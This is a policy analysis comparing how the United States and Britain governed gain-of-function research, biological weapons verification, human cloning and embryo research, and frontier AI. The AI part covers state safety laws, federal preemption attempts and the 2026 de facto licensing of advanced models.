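| Merged policy, May 2024 | White House science office, after the advisory board's 2023 report | More agents and experiments, federally funded | Cancelled a day before it took effect |
| Executive order, May 2025 | President | Suspended federal funding for seven kinds of outcome | Still in force |
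| Replacement policy, July 2026 | White House science office | Banned federal funding for those outcomes, for any agent | Awaiting guidance |

All six were executive rules. Scientists and the advisory board supplied much of their content up to 2024, but the White House decided when to act.

### Congress, Florida and private laboratories

No overarching US federal law on laboratory safety and security carries enforceable penalties, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025). The partial exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates who may hold, use or transfer listed pathogens and toxins, including in private laboratories. Congress greatly strengthened the program in 2002, after someone mailed anthrax spores to senators and journalists. A private laboratory that altered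 an unlisted virus with its own money would generally fall outside federal rules.

The 2025 order gave officials 180 days to write a strategy for privately funded research and to propose legislation wherever they lacked authority. In July 2026, more than eight months after that deadline, the new policy promised only that a working group would "explore" the matter. The policy acknowledges in a footnote that stopping all such research would take a statute. Institutions that receive federal money for life sciences must report their privately funded work of this kind every year. The policy strongly encourages institutions that take no federal money to adopt similar rules, and warns that refusing may count against them if they ever apply for it.

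Congress has come closest to acting with the Risky Research Review Act, sponsored by the Republican senator Rand Paul. It would create a board inside the executive branch to approve or refuse federal funding for high-risk life science research, whereas the board in the 2026 policy only makes recommendations. The Senate homeland security committee passed the bill by 8 votes to 1 in 2024, but it never reached the Senate floor (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The committee passed it again by 11 to 2 in July 2025, with the Democrats Ruben Gallego and Andy Kim voting against (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). No floor vote appears to have followed.

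Other members of Congress proposed harsher or simpler measures. A Senate bill of February 2025 would cut off research grants to institutions that make certain viruses more infectious, according to GAO, the audit office of Congress. A House bill, H.R. 4729, would turn Trump's order into a statute. None of these bills would regulate a private laboratory that seeks nothing from the government. Congress takes the same approach to embryo research, which it refuses to fund but does not prohibit.

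Florida went further in May 2023, when Governor Ron DeSantis signed a statewide ban on research likely to create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, regardless of who funds it. The ban covers private work that federal rules don't cover, but a laboratory can avoid it by moving to another state. It was easier to enact because Florida was not a centre of this research. In Wisconsin, where Kawaoka works, Republican legislators proposed a similar ban the same year, but the university opposed it and it did not pass.

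### The inspection protocol of 2001

The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, forbids countries to develop, make or stockpile biological weapons but assigns no one to check compliance. Its members began negotiating an inspection protocol in 1995, and by spring 2001 the chairman, the Hungarian diplomat Tibor Tóth, had a complete draft. Under it, countries would declare their most relevant laboratories and factories, a new organisation would make short visits to a random selection of them, and any member could request an investigation of a suspected violation.

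On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support the draft protocol and that no rewording would fix it. His first main objection was that it would not catch cheats, because the equipment that makes a vaccine can also make a weapon, and a small plant can be cleaned before inspectors arrive. His second was that it would expose American biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. American officials also feared that countries such as Iran would use the protocol to attack export controls on biological equipment. In December John Bolton, a senior State Department official, proposed ending the negotiators' mandate, and the conference adjourned for a year.

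Drug companies had been lobbying against random visits since the Clinton administration. They feared that a rival could learn a great deal from seeing how a firm grows its cells, and that a visit might start rumours about a harmless factory. Their trade association would accept investigations of specific suspicions if enough governments first agreed that there were grounds. In 1994 Russian officials had toured Pfizer plants in the United States under a separate agreement with the American and British governments, and the industry later cited that experience as a reason not to let in foreign inspectors.

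The defence and intelligence agencies also had secrets to protect. In September 2001 the *New York Times* revealed that the CIA had built and tested a model of a Soviet germ bomb, and that the Pentagon had assembled a small germ factory from commercial parts to see whether terrorists could do the same. Officials said both projects were defensive and therefore legal. Under an inspection protocol, they might have had to declare the projects or explain them to countries that would not have believed the explanation.

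It is hard to tell which lobby mattered more, because the companies and the agencies wanted the same thing. The Clinton administration had publicly supported inspections but argued for narrower declarations and fewer visits, so the range of agreements that could win approval in the United States was already small before George W. Bush took office. The new administration's dislike of arms control treaties then eliminated what was left.

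Critics, including many European officials, replied that inspections would be useful even if they missed some cheating, because a cheating government would have to hide more and lie more consistently. They said the host country would control what inspectors saw, and that inspectors had been entering chemical plants under similar rules since 1997 without ruining any company's business. They also complained that Washington was calling the draft too weak after its own diplomats had helped weaken it. Some American experts agreed that the text was weak but wanted tougher inspections instead of none.

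Iraq provides evidence for both sides. After the 1991 Gulf War, UN inspectors had far greater powers there than the protocol would have given its inspectors, yet Iraq denied having a biological weapons programme for four years. That supports Mahley's view that short visits by invitation would find little. But Iraq admitted the programme in 1995, after inspectors compared records and showed that it had imported tonnes more nutrient for growing bacteria than its hospitals could have used. Routine declarations would have allowed the same kind of comparison.

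The companies' fears were a weaker argument against inspections than the problem of detection, because American law had already dealt with the same fears over chemicals. Chemical manufacturers had helped to negotiate the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Senate approved it in 1997 by 74 votes to 26. The act implementing it requires a warrant if a company refuses inspectors entry, which answers the constitutional objection that inspections could be unreasonable searches. It also lets the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. Congress could have written similar protections for drug companies. But other governments can claim the same exceptions, and inspections that a president can refuse will not reassure rivals for long.

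The difference lay mostly in what the industries expected to gain. Chemical companies would have faced trade restrictions if their country stayed out of the chemical treaty, and they wanted to repair a poor reputation. Drug companies expected only burdens from the protocol, and no domestic group with comparable influence wanted it.

The refusal lasted much longer than any American landmine policy, though it too was only an executive decision. In 2009 Barack Obama's administration told the convention's members that it would not seek to revive the protocol. Joe Biden's administration supported a working group that the members set up in 2022 to discuss compliance and verification again, but did not endorse the old protocol.

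### A verification system run by AI

At the UN General Assembly on 23 September 2025, Trump said his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention by developing "an AI verification system that everyone can trust". This was a change of tone for the United States, which had doubted for 24 years that anyone could verify the treaty. He did not explain what the system would examine or who would run it.

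No public design or draft agreement appears to have followed by December 2026. In its July 2026 policy, the administration encouraged other countries to stop gain-of-function research, and officials repeated the appeal when announcing the policy, according to MyChesCo's *HHS Bars Federal Funding for High-Risk Gain-of-Function Research*. The policy contains no proposal for verifying compliance with the convention. It mentions AI mainly to exempt purely computational research from the ban and to set up a group to monitor the field.

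Software could plausibly do part of the job by comparing declarations with scientific papers, trade records and satellite images, much as the inspectors in Iraq compared import records with hospital needs. This would avoid most of the drug companies' objections because no one would have to enter their buildings. But an unexplained purchase is only a reason to ask questions, and someone would eventually have to inspect the site. The government would then face the same argument with the same companies and agencies as in 2001.

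### Does self-regulation delay the law?

Scientists have often limited their own work before governments did, and critics suspect that they do it to keep legislators away. The best evidence is from the 1970s. When researchers learned to splice genes, they halted some experiments in 1974 and agreed on precautions the next year at a conference at Asilomar, in California. In 1976 the NIH turned these into guidelines for the research it funded. Members of Congress introduced more than a dozen bills to regulate gene splicing, but scientists lobbied against them, arguing that the guidelines were enough, and none passed. The NIH did not propose replacing the guidelines until August 2026, when its *Request for Comment* (2026) set out a broader policy covering all biological hazards. That policy would also be a condition of funding.

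The lack of a federal statute on gene splicing did little harm, because the feared dangers mostly did not materialise. In 1977 the city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, made the NIH guidelines binding on all laboratories within its limits, whether or not the NIH funded their work. City councillors could not have written such rules themselves. Biotechnology companies later settled there in large numbers.

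The flu researchers' halt of 2012 did not delay government rules either. A dual-use policy came out during the halt, and two more documents came out within weeks of its end. Wolinetz (2024), a former head of science policy at the NIH, told the Senate that each American policy had taken years of work with experts, advisory boards and Congress, and that the result was arguably the most rigorous system in the world. She helped run that system, so she is not a neutral witness. Lipsitch's and Gronvall's reactions partly support her, because both preferred the 2024 policy, which grew out of that process, to the 2026 policy, which mostly expands a list in a presidential order. But nobody knows whether laboratories would have found the 2024 rules workable, because they never had to follow them.

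The 2024 policy was never a statute, so years of consultation did not make it harder to cancel. Some researchers wanted more than voluntary limits and funding rules. Four months before Trump's order, *Envisioning an Independent Bioresponsibility Authority* (Snyder, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) proposed an independent body to oversee the life sciences.

The clearest current test is the sale of made-to-order DNA, which someone could use to build a virus. Leading suppliers agreed in 2009 to screen orders and customers voluntarily. The U.S. government recommended screening in 2010 and later made it a condition of federal grants. By July 2027, NIH-funded scientists must buy only from suppliers that meet the new national policy. This rule was workable because the industry already had screening methods. But a buyer without a federal grant can still go to a supplier that does not screen. Seventeen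 years after the companies began screening, Congress has not closed this gap by making the voluntary practice law, although the legislative text already exists, according to NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees*.

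## Human cloning and embryo research in Britain and the United States

Almost every government that joined the cloning debate wanted to prevent the birth of cloned babies. Britain made reproductive cloning a crime in 2001, within three weeks of a court ruling that exposed a gap in its law. The United States has no federal law against it, because Congress could not agree on whether to ban the cloning of embryos for research as well. A British regulator licenses every laboratory that does embryo research, whoever pays for it, while Congress mostly withholds federal money, as it does for research on dangerous pathogens.

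### One technique, two uses

In cell nuclear replacement, scientists replace the nucleus of an unfertilised egg with the nucleus of a body cell. If the egg begins to divide, it becomes an embryo with almost the same genes as the donor of the body cell. Scientists in Scotland used this method to create Dolly the sheep, who was born in 1996.

Reproductive cloning means placing such an embryo in a womb so that a child is born. Research cloning, which its supporters call therapeutic cloning, means growing the embryo in a dish for a few days and then taking stem cells from it, which destroys the embryo. Scientists hoped to turn these cells into tissue that a patient's body would not reject.

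A law that bans only reproductive cloning allows scientists to make cloned embryos but forbids anyone to let them develop into babies. People who believe that an embryo has a right to life thought such a law worse than none, because it seemed to give official approval to creating life in order to destroy it. Their opponents thought that a total ban would sacrifice patients to protect a cluster of cells.

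The medical hopes went well beyond the evidence. A South Korean team reported in 2004 and 2005 that it had made stem cells from cloned human embryos, but it had fabricated the results. Nobody succeeded until 2013, and by then scientists could make similar cells from ordinary skin.

### From the Warnock report to the 1990 Act

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee of 16, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, what the law should allow. Its 1984 report recommended a licensing authority and a 14-day limit on keeping embryos for research. At about 14 days a band of cells called the primitive streak appears, and the embryo can no longer split into twins. Warnock wanted a limit set in days because "everyone can count up to 14", as BioEdge's *Another call to abolish the 14-day rule for human embryo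 research* (2026) recalls. Three members opposed all research on embryos. Four more opposed creating embryos specially for research, so the committee approved the practice by only nine to seven.

In February 1985, after the report, MPs voted 238 to 66 for a bill by Enoch Powell that would have ended embryo research, and its opponents stopped it only by using up the available time. Scientists then set up a voluntary licensing body and spent five years lobbying. Ministers avoided choosing a side. Veitch reported in *U.K. Embryo Research Law Is Now in Embryo* that they offered Parliament alternative clauses, one allowing research under strict limits and the other effectively banning it. Shortly before the vote in April 1990, a London team that included Robert Winston announced the first pregnancies from embryos tested for inherited disease. MPs voted 364 to 193 to allow research.

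The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990 made it a crime to create, keep or use a human embryo outside the body without a licence. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which grants the licences and inspects the laboratories, was the world's first regulator of its kind. Neither its chair nor its deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher. British law now divides decisions among three levels.

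| Decision | Who makes it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limits | Parliament, by an Act | The 14-day limit; the ban on reproductive cloning |
| Wider purposes and some new treatments | Ministers, by regulations that both Houses must approve but cannot amend | Stem cell research, 2001; mitochondrial donation, 2015 |
| Particular projects and clinics | The HFEA, by licence | Research cloning, 2004; gene editing of embryos for research, 2016 |

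### The gap that Quintavalle found

The 1990 Act defined an embryo as "a live human embryo where fertilisation is complete", but cell nuclear replacement involves no fertilisation. In 1997 a committee of MPs advised the government to change the definition (Jones, 2001, *Human Cloning*). The government relied instead on a barrister's advice that judges would interpret the Act according to its purpose.

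Bruno Quintavalle of the Pro-Life Alliance, which wanted a ban on all cloning, took the government to court. On 15 November 2001, in *Regina (on the Application of Bruno Quintavalle on Behalf of Pro-Life Alliance)*, Mr Justice Crane held that cloned embryos fell outside the Act, so anyone could make one and put it in a womb without a licence. Within hours, the Italian fertility doctor Severino Antinori told the BBC that he planned to come to Britain to do cloning research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Britain rushes to close legal loophole on human cloning*.

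The government appealed, but without waiting for the result it introduced a bill making it an offence, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to place in a woman a human embryo created other than by fertilisation. The House of Lords, the upper chamber, debated the bill on 26 November, and Parliament passed it three days later. Lady Knight, a Conservative, told the Lords that "rushed legislation and good law are bad bedfellows", according to Hansard (2001), the record of parliamentary debates. She objected that the bill did not stop anyone from making cloned embryos, putting them in animals or exporting them. Lord Hunt, the minister, replied that he had deliberately kept the bill narrow because the government wanted to permit research cloning under licence.

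The Court of Appeal reversed Crane's ruling in January 2002, and in March 2003 the law lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously upheld the reversal. They held that Parliament had meant to regulate all human embryos outside the body and had mentioned fertilisation only because nobody in 1990 knew of another way to make one. Judges could therefore apply the 1990 wording to cloned embryos. According to BioNews' *Interpreting the House of Lords decision on cloning*, this left the law as the government had always assumed it to be.

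Opponents had a serious argument. The 1990 Act forbade scientists to replace the nucleus of an embryo's cell, which was the form of cloning that Parliament knew about. *Shoddy judgement from Law Lords*, an objector's commentary in BioNews, took this as proof that Parliament meant to ban cloning altogether. The law lords answered that an unfertilised egg is not an embryo, so the prohibition did not apply. They read the prohibition literally but the definition of an embryo flexibly. Still, a literal reading of both would have left cloned embryos with no legal protection at all, which Parliament can hardly have wanted.

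The Pro-Life Alliance had forced the government to act but got only the part of the ban that the government already supported. The HFEA licensed the first research cloning in August 2004.

### Mitochondrial donation

Mitochondria supply cells with energy and carry a little DNA of their own, which children inherit from their mothers. Faults in this DNA can cause severe or fatal disease. In the method British doctors use, they fertilise the mother's egg and a donor's, then replace the nuclear DNA in the donor's egg with the parents'. The child has the parents' nuclear genes and the donor's mitochondria, and a daughter can pass those mitochondria on.

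In 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to permit this by regulations. The HFEA then organised scientific reviews and a public consultation. Some opponents, including church leaders, wanted more safety research or feared that Britain was starting to accept inherited genetic changes. In February 2015 MPs approved the regulations by 382 to 128, and the Lords rejected an attempt to delay them by 280 to 48.

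Ten years later, in July 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the births of eight babies to seven women. In six of the newborns, the level of faulty mitochondrial DNA was 95 to 100 percent lower than in the mother's fertilised egg, and in the other two it was 77 to 88 percent lower. All eight were developing normally. The results are good, but the group is small, and doctors will need years to find out whether the faulty DNA increases as the children grow.

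### The American bills

In July 2001 the House of Representatives voted 265 to 162 for a total ban on human cloning, with up to ten years in prison for offenders. The House passed a similar bill in February 2003 by 241 to 155. Both times it first rejected an alternative that would have banned only reproductive cloning. President George W. Bush supported the total ban.

In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Democrat, sponsored a total ban. A rival bipartisan group, including the conservative Republican Orrin Hatch, wanted to ban reproductive cloning and regulate research. The Senate voted on neither bill. Neither side had the 60 votes it needed to end debate, and in 2002 their leaders could not agree on how to hold a vote.

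Most members of Congress would probably have supported a ban on reproductive cloning if it had been the only question. But supporters of a total ban preferred no law to one that allowed cloning for research, and they could block such a law. The House defeated a partial ban by 213 to 204 in 2007.

The United States has no federal statute banning human cloning, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medical trials, has claimed since 1998 that nobody may try to clone a person without its permission. Some states have passed their own bans. Scientists may use private money to clone embryos for research in states that allow it.

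### What Washington asked for at the UN

In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to prepare a treaty against reproductive cloning. France and Germany had proposed the treaty, and hardly any government disagreed with its aim. The United States, Costa Rica and others insisted that it also ban research cloning, while Belgium led the countries that wanted to leave research to national law. In November 2003 the General Assembly's legal committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question. A year later it gave up on a treaty and started work on a non-binding declaration.

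The draft UN Declaration on Human Cloning calls on states to ban all forms of human cloning "inasmuch as they are incompatible with human dignity" and with protecting human life. A government could read this as a total ban or as a ban only on cloning that it considered a violation of human dignity. Some supporters recommended the text because it was ambiguous, but the British delegate said he could not in good faith vote for words that others could interpret as a total ban, according to the United Nations' *Legal Committee Recommends UN Declaration on Human Cloning to General Assembly* (2005). A Belgian amendment to replace the paragraph on cloning failed by 55 votes to 52.

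The UN General Assembly adopted the Declaration on Human Cloning on 8 March 2005 by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions, so only 44 percent of members voted for it. Most Islamic countries abstained because there was no consensus. Countries' votes often did not match their own laws.

| Country | Law on cloning at the time | Vote |
|---|---|---|
| United States | No federal ban on either use | For |
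| Germany | Both uses banned | For |
| Britain | Reproductive cloning banned, research licensed | Against |
| Canada | Both uses banned | Against |
| Norway | Both uses banned | Against |

Norway's delegate saw no merit in a declaration without legal force, and Canada's delegate regretted the division it had caused. China, Japan, France, India and South Korea also voted against it. Spain spoke against postponing the treaty talks in 2003 but voted against the declaration after a Socialist government replaced a conservative one.

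Bush welcomed the result, and The Washington Times (2005) reported that his administration had worked for it behind the scenes. But he had asked other countries for a ban that he could not get through his own Senate. Ratifying a treaty would have taken 67 senators, more than ever supported the total ban. If other countries had agreed to one, the United States would probably have failed to ratify it, which Putnam calls involuntary defection.

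The insistence on a total ban also prevented a treaty against reproductive cloning, which nearly all governments could have got approved at home. The UN declaration adopted instead changed little, and Britain and Japan announced at once that they would continue to allow cloning for research.

### A ban that expires every year

In 2015 Congress did restrict one kind of embryo work, by adding a rider to the law that funds the FDA. A rider is a condition that has little to do with a bill's main purpose. Robert Aderholt, a Republican from Alabama, introduced this one, and it became law that December. It stops the FDA from considering any trial in which scientists deliberately create or alter a human embryo to carry a genetic change its descendants could inherit.

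An American drug trial can normally begin 30 days after the FDA receives the application, unless the agency objects. If Congress had only forbidden the agency to review these applications, they might have taken effect by default. The fiscal 2025 bills deal with this by treating such applications as never received, according to the text reproduced by ERLC (2024), the public policy arm of the Southern Baptists.

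The rider also blocks mitochondrial donation. The New York doctor John Zhang took a patient to Mexico for it, and the baby was born in 2016. The FDA later told him to stop marketing the procedure.

| | American rider | British statute |
|---|---|---|
| What it does | Makes permission for a trial unobtainable | Makes it a crime to place an edited embryo in a woman |
| Mitochondrial donation | Blocked | Allowed under licence since 2015 |
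| If legislators do nothing | Expires with the funding law | Continues |
| How to end it | Leave it out of the next funding law | Pass a new Act |

The rider is much weaker on paper, but it has survived more than ten years and three changes of party in the White House. Negotiators usually start from the previous year's text, so whoever wants to remove a rider has to make the case for it. In May 2019, six months after the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the first gene-edited babies, a House panel led by Democrats dropped the rider. Wagner's *House Appropriators Include Historic Rider to Restrict Gene Editing Review at FDA* reports that the full committee restored it by voice vote less than two weeks later.

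The rider also had supporters outside the anti-abortion movement. In *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification*, Darnovsky (2019) defended it as a barrier to reckless experiments, although her organisation supports abortion rights. An older rider, the Dickey-Wicker Amendment, has since 1996 barred federal money for research that creates or destroys embryos. By contrast, Patrick Leahy's moratorium on landmine exports seems to have lapsed, perhaps because few people were still paying attention to it.

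Temporary funding laws normally keep the previous year's conditions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend one such law from 11 December 2026 to 19 March 2027, so the rider will probably continue too. Annual renewal has kept the ban in place without a proper debate in Congress. That could change, because Origin Genomics, a New York company, is trying to show that the benefits of editing disease genes in embryos outweigh the risks (Stein, 2026, *Making gene-edited babies is illegal*).

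### Why the British settlement lasted

Parliament has amended the 1990 Act substantially only once, in 2008, and has kept both the regulator and the 14-day limit. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics, an independent British ethics body, credits the Act's long life to the ethical foundations of the Warnock report. This explanation seems incomplete. In 1979, five years before Warnock, an ethics board advising the American government also judged embryo research acceptable up to 14 days, but the government let the board lapse, and no statute or regulator followed. In Britain, MPs voted for Powell's ban only months after the Warnock report came out.

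The regulator probably mattered more. Because the HFEA could license research cloning and gene editing under existing law, scientists did not need Parliament's permission for each new technique, and opponents had fewer chances to reopen the whole argument. When a change did need Parliament's approval, ministers could put one set of regulations to a yes-or-no vote.

Keeping the bill narrow also helped Britain legislate quickly. In 2001 ministers asked Parliament to ban only reproductive cloning, which nearly everyone opposed, and the ban became law within days. They could separate reproductive cloning from research only because Parliament had already accepted embryo research in 1990. Congress had not settled that question, so each cloning bill became a vote on the status of the embryo.

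A British government with a Commons majority can pass an urgent law quickly, whereas an American bill has to pass the House and the Senate, where it usually needs 60 votes to advance. British party leaders mostly treated embryo questions as matters of conscience, so the two main parties divided over them less sharply than American parties did.

For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive in the lab for 14 days, so the survival of the 14-day limit is weaker evidence of a good settlement than it seems. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to report from an independent ethics body*, the ethicist Anna Smajdor says the limit did little or nothing to restrict scientists when Parliament set it. Researchers first came close to the limit in 2016, and it is only now being seriously tested.

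### Did the settlement exclude moral objections?

Opponents of embryo research could speak and vote at every stage, and in 1985 they nearly won. Religious figures also served on the regulator. Baroness Deech, a former chair, told the Lords in June 2026 that its members had included a bishop, a rabbi and an actress (Hansard, 2026).

But a member of the HFEA has to apply an Act that permits research, so a member who thinks all such research is wrong can at most argue for stricter licences. Lady Knight's complaint about procedure was stronger, because Parliament could not amend the regulations of January 2001, which opened the way to stem cell research, and the Lords had a single day for the cloning bill that followed.

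Right To Life UK, a campaign group, accuses the HFEA of ignoring its own consultation. The regulator recommended loosening the 14-day limit although most respondents had opposed the change. People choose whether to answer a consultation, however, so the responses do not measure public opinion.

Smajdor worries instead that the public accepts each extension because scientists promise cures, although earlier promises about embryonic stem cells now seem exaggerated. Even people with no religious objection could share her criticism, since the researchers who predict the benefits also gain when the research is permitted.

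### Proposals to change the limits

The HFEA proposed a 28-day limit in 2024. In December 2026 the Nuffield Council on Bioethics (2026) recommended 30 days, which would let scientists study how the neural tube, the forerunner of the brain and spinal cord, closes. Each project would have to justify its own limit of up to 30 days, which the HFEA would enforce as a licence condition. The council had consulted experts and a citizens' summit of about 110 people. Supporters expect the research to help explain miscarriage and birth defects.

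The regulator also wants power over clinics that operate online, and the power to issue fines. The HFEA's *House of Lords debate* (2026) explains that its main sanctions at present are to suspend or remove a licence, which can harm a clinic's patients. Lord Winston, whose team's work had helped to win the vote in 1990, told the Lords that the HFEA was no longer fit for purpose and that IVF should be treated like other medicine. Deech replied that other countries had admired and copied the regulator.

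Embryo models could cause the same kind of trouble as cloned embryos did in 2001. Scientists make them from stem cells, without fertilisation, and they increasingly resemble real embryos. In Britain, only a voluntary code governs them. The Nuffield Council wants Parliament to define them as distinct from embryos and to ban implanting them. It says Australian regulators have effectively halted the research by treating the models as embryos.

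In June 2026 the government told the Lords that it had no time to reform the Act in the current session. The 14-day limit therefore stays in force, although the regulator that enforces it has asked Parliament to change it.

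## Frontier AI rules in the United States

The United States has no federal statute on frontier AI safety, just as it has none on human cloning. California and New York have passed their own, and the president has acted through executive orders, export controls and a voluntary agreement with six companies. Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025 promising to leave the industry alone, but seventeen months later his administration made Anthropic, a leading AI company, withdraw its two most advanced models.

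### The position abroad

In November 2023, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration at a summit in Britain. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm and promised to work together on the risks, but took on no specific duties.

Two days before the summit, Joe Biden signed an executive order that did impose duties at home. Companies had to tell the government when they trained a model using more than a set amount of computation, and share the results of their safety tests. NOTUS, a Washington news site, reports that technology groups threatened to challenge the order and that Trump scrapped it on his first day back in office, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it.

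Three weeks later, at a summit in Paris, the United States refused to sign a declaration that about sixty governments endorsed. Vice President JD Vance warned there that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. The Paris text was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and had little on catastrophic risk, so refusing it was less of a break with Bletchley than it seemed. The United States never renounced the Bletchley Declaration, which had committed it to little. In February 2026 it endorsed another non-binding declaration at a summit in New Delhi, although Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said there that the United States rejected global governance of AI.

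Trump's main concern has been staying ahead of China. In May 2026 he called off the signing of an order on frontier models because he disliked the text and did not want to get in the way of the country's lead, Fortune (2026) reported. "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," he said. In September he ordered the government to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). His administration does not appear to have proposed any international agreement on frontier AI safety. Biden signed a Council of Europe treaty on AI in 2024, but the United States has not ratified it.

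### State laws, and the attempts to block them

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train to write safety plans, hire outside auditors and keep the ability to shut a model down. The state could have sued them over serious harm. Google, Meta, OpenAI and several California Democrats in Congress opposed the bill. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it judged models by their size instead of how people used them, and might give the public false confidence.

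A year later, in September 2025, Newsom signed SB 53. The law requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but each company decides what level of risk is acceptable. Developers must also report serious incidents to the state and may not punish whistleblowers. Fines can reach $1 million per violation.

New York's legislature passed a version of the RAISE Act in June 2025 that would have barred companies from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December only after legislators had agreed to bring it close to California's law, and it takes effect in January 2027. In both California and New York, the legislature wanted limits on the models themselves, but the governor, who could veto the bill, would accept only disclosure requirements. Illinois legislators passed a frontier safety bill in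 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

SB 53 will probably matter outside California, because the leading companies are based there and are unlikely to write a separate safety framework for each state. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, argues that how California implements the law will affect AI governance across the country and abroad. The report is not neutral about the law, because its co-author Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar helped lead the expert group that Newsom set up after his veto.

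The industry's allies in Washington tried to block state AI laws through preemption, in which federal law overrides state law on the same subject. In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, led the effort to remove it, partly to protect a Tennessee law against AI imitations of musicians. Republican governors had also objected to the provision.

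The vote made preemption look more unpopular than it was. A compromise had collapsed hours earlier, and even Ted Cruz, who had championed the provision, voted to remove it. But the result showed that senators would not block state laws without replacing them.

In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and agencies to consider withholding some federal money from states that had them. A president cannot cancel a state law by order, so the government has to persuade a judge that the law conflicts with the Constitution or with federal law. California was still implementing SB 53 in November 2026.

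In Congress, each attempt at preemption has been narrower than the one before.

| Date | Proposal | State laws it would override |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | House budget bill | Most AI laws, for ten years |
| June 2026 | Draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act | Laws on developing AI, for three years |
| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, first version | Laws covering three specific functions |
| November to December 2026 | Revised FRONTIER Act, MONITOR Act and SAFE AI Act draft | None that are stricter than the federal rules |

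The June draft came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democrat who would accept preemption, and Trahan wrote that the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model had motivated her to support a bill, according to the Institute for Law & AI. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) notes that the idea had already brought her significant criticism.

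Preemption probably shrank because the result of passing no federal law, which Putnam would call "no deal," had changed. In the summer of 2025, no deal meant no frontier safety law anywhere in the country. By late 2026 it meant keeping SB 53, with New York's law about to take effect, so a weak federal law that replaced both would be a loss for a Democrat who cared about safety. Meanwhile, companies and many Republicans wanted a single national standard more as more states legislated. The new bills do not offer one, which may be why Obernolte has not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act.

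### Early access and export controls

The administration's attitude changed in April 2026, when Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos, whose ability to find software flaws alarmed intelligence officials. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reports that early drafts of the subsequent executive order gave the government 90 days of access to new models before release. The order Trump signed on 2 June reduced this to 30 days.

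The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets up a procedure with three steps:

1. The director of the National Security Agency decides, using classified tests of hacking ability, whether a model is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
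3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can protect critical infrastructure.

Companies take part voluntarily, and the order states that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". It covers only hacking, so it would not apply to a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into computers.

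Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of Mythos, on 9 June. Three days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force the company to withdraw both Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which did not return until 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). The Brennan Center (2026) described the measure as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable 5. Anthropic had to withdraw the models from everyone, probably because a company with customers worldwide cannot easily tell which of them are foreigners.

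On 26 June OpenAI confirmed that, under pressure from the administration, it would at first release its GPT-5.6 models only to organisations the government had vetted. The company said it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default" (RANE, *From Laissez Faire to Licensing*, 2026).

The order and the practice were therefore very different. Just Security argued that courts would quickly stop a president who required permits for AI models without statutory authority. But the Commerce Department already had statutory power over exports, and used it to get the effect of a permit. The liberal Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework "voluntary" in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a think tank closer to the right, reached the same conclusion.

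Security fears explain the restrictions on Anthropic and OpenAI better than the government's quarrel with Anthropic over military contracts. Some suspect that the government was punishing Anthropic, and Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* doubts that officials were seriously frightened by the company's model. But the government restricted OpenAI's model two weeks later without any comparable quarrel, and it allowed Anthropic's models back within three weeks. The quarrel may still explain why officials asked OpenAI but compelled Anthropic.

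The administration reportedly finished its early-access framework in August but did not publish it, and The Information reported in early November that officials were still refusing to release information about it. Companies therefore have to satisfy conditions that outsiders cannot read or criticise. Congress had to pass a law to see Trump's 2018 cyber directive, and it may have to do the same to see this framework.

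The American position on frontier AI changed direction under the same president, whereas the landmine and drone rules changed with the presidency. Lantis expects new capabilities to make leaders reconsider their commitments, and Mythos led Trump to do so. All of his measures on frontier AI are still executive rules.

### The July break-in and the September accord

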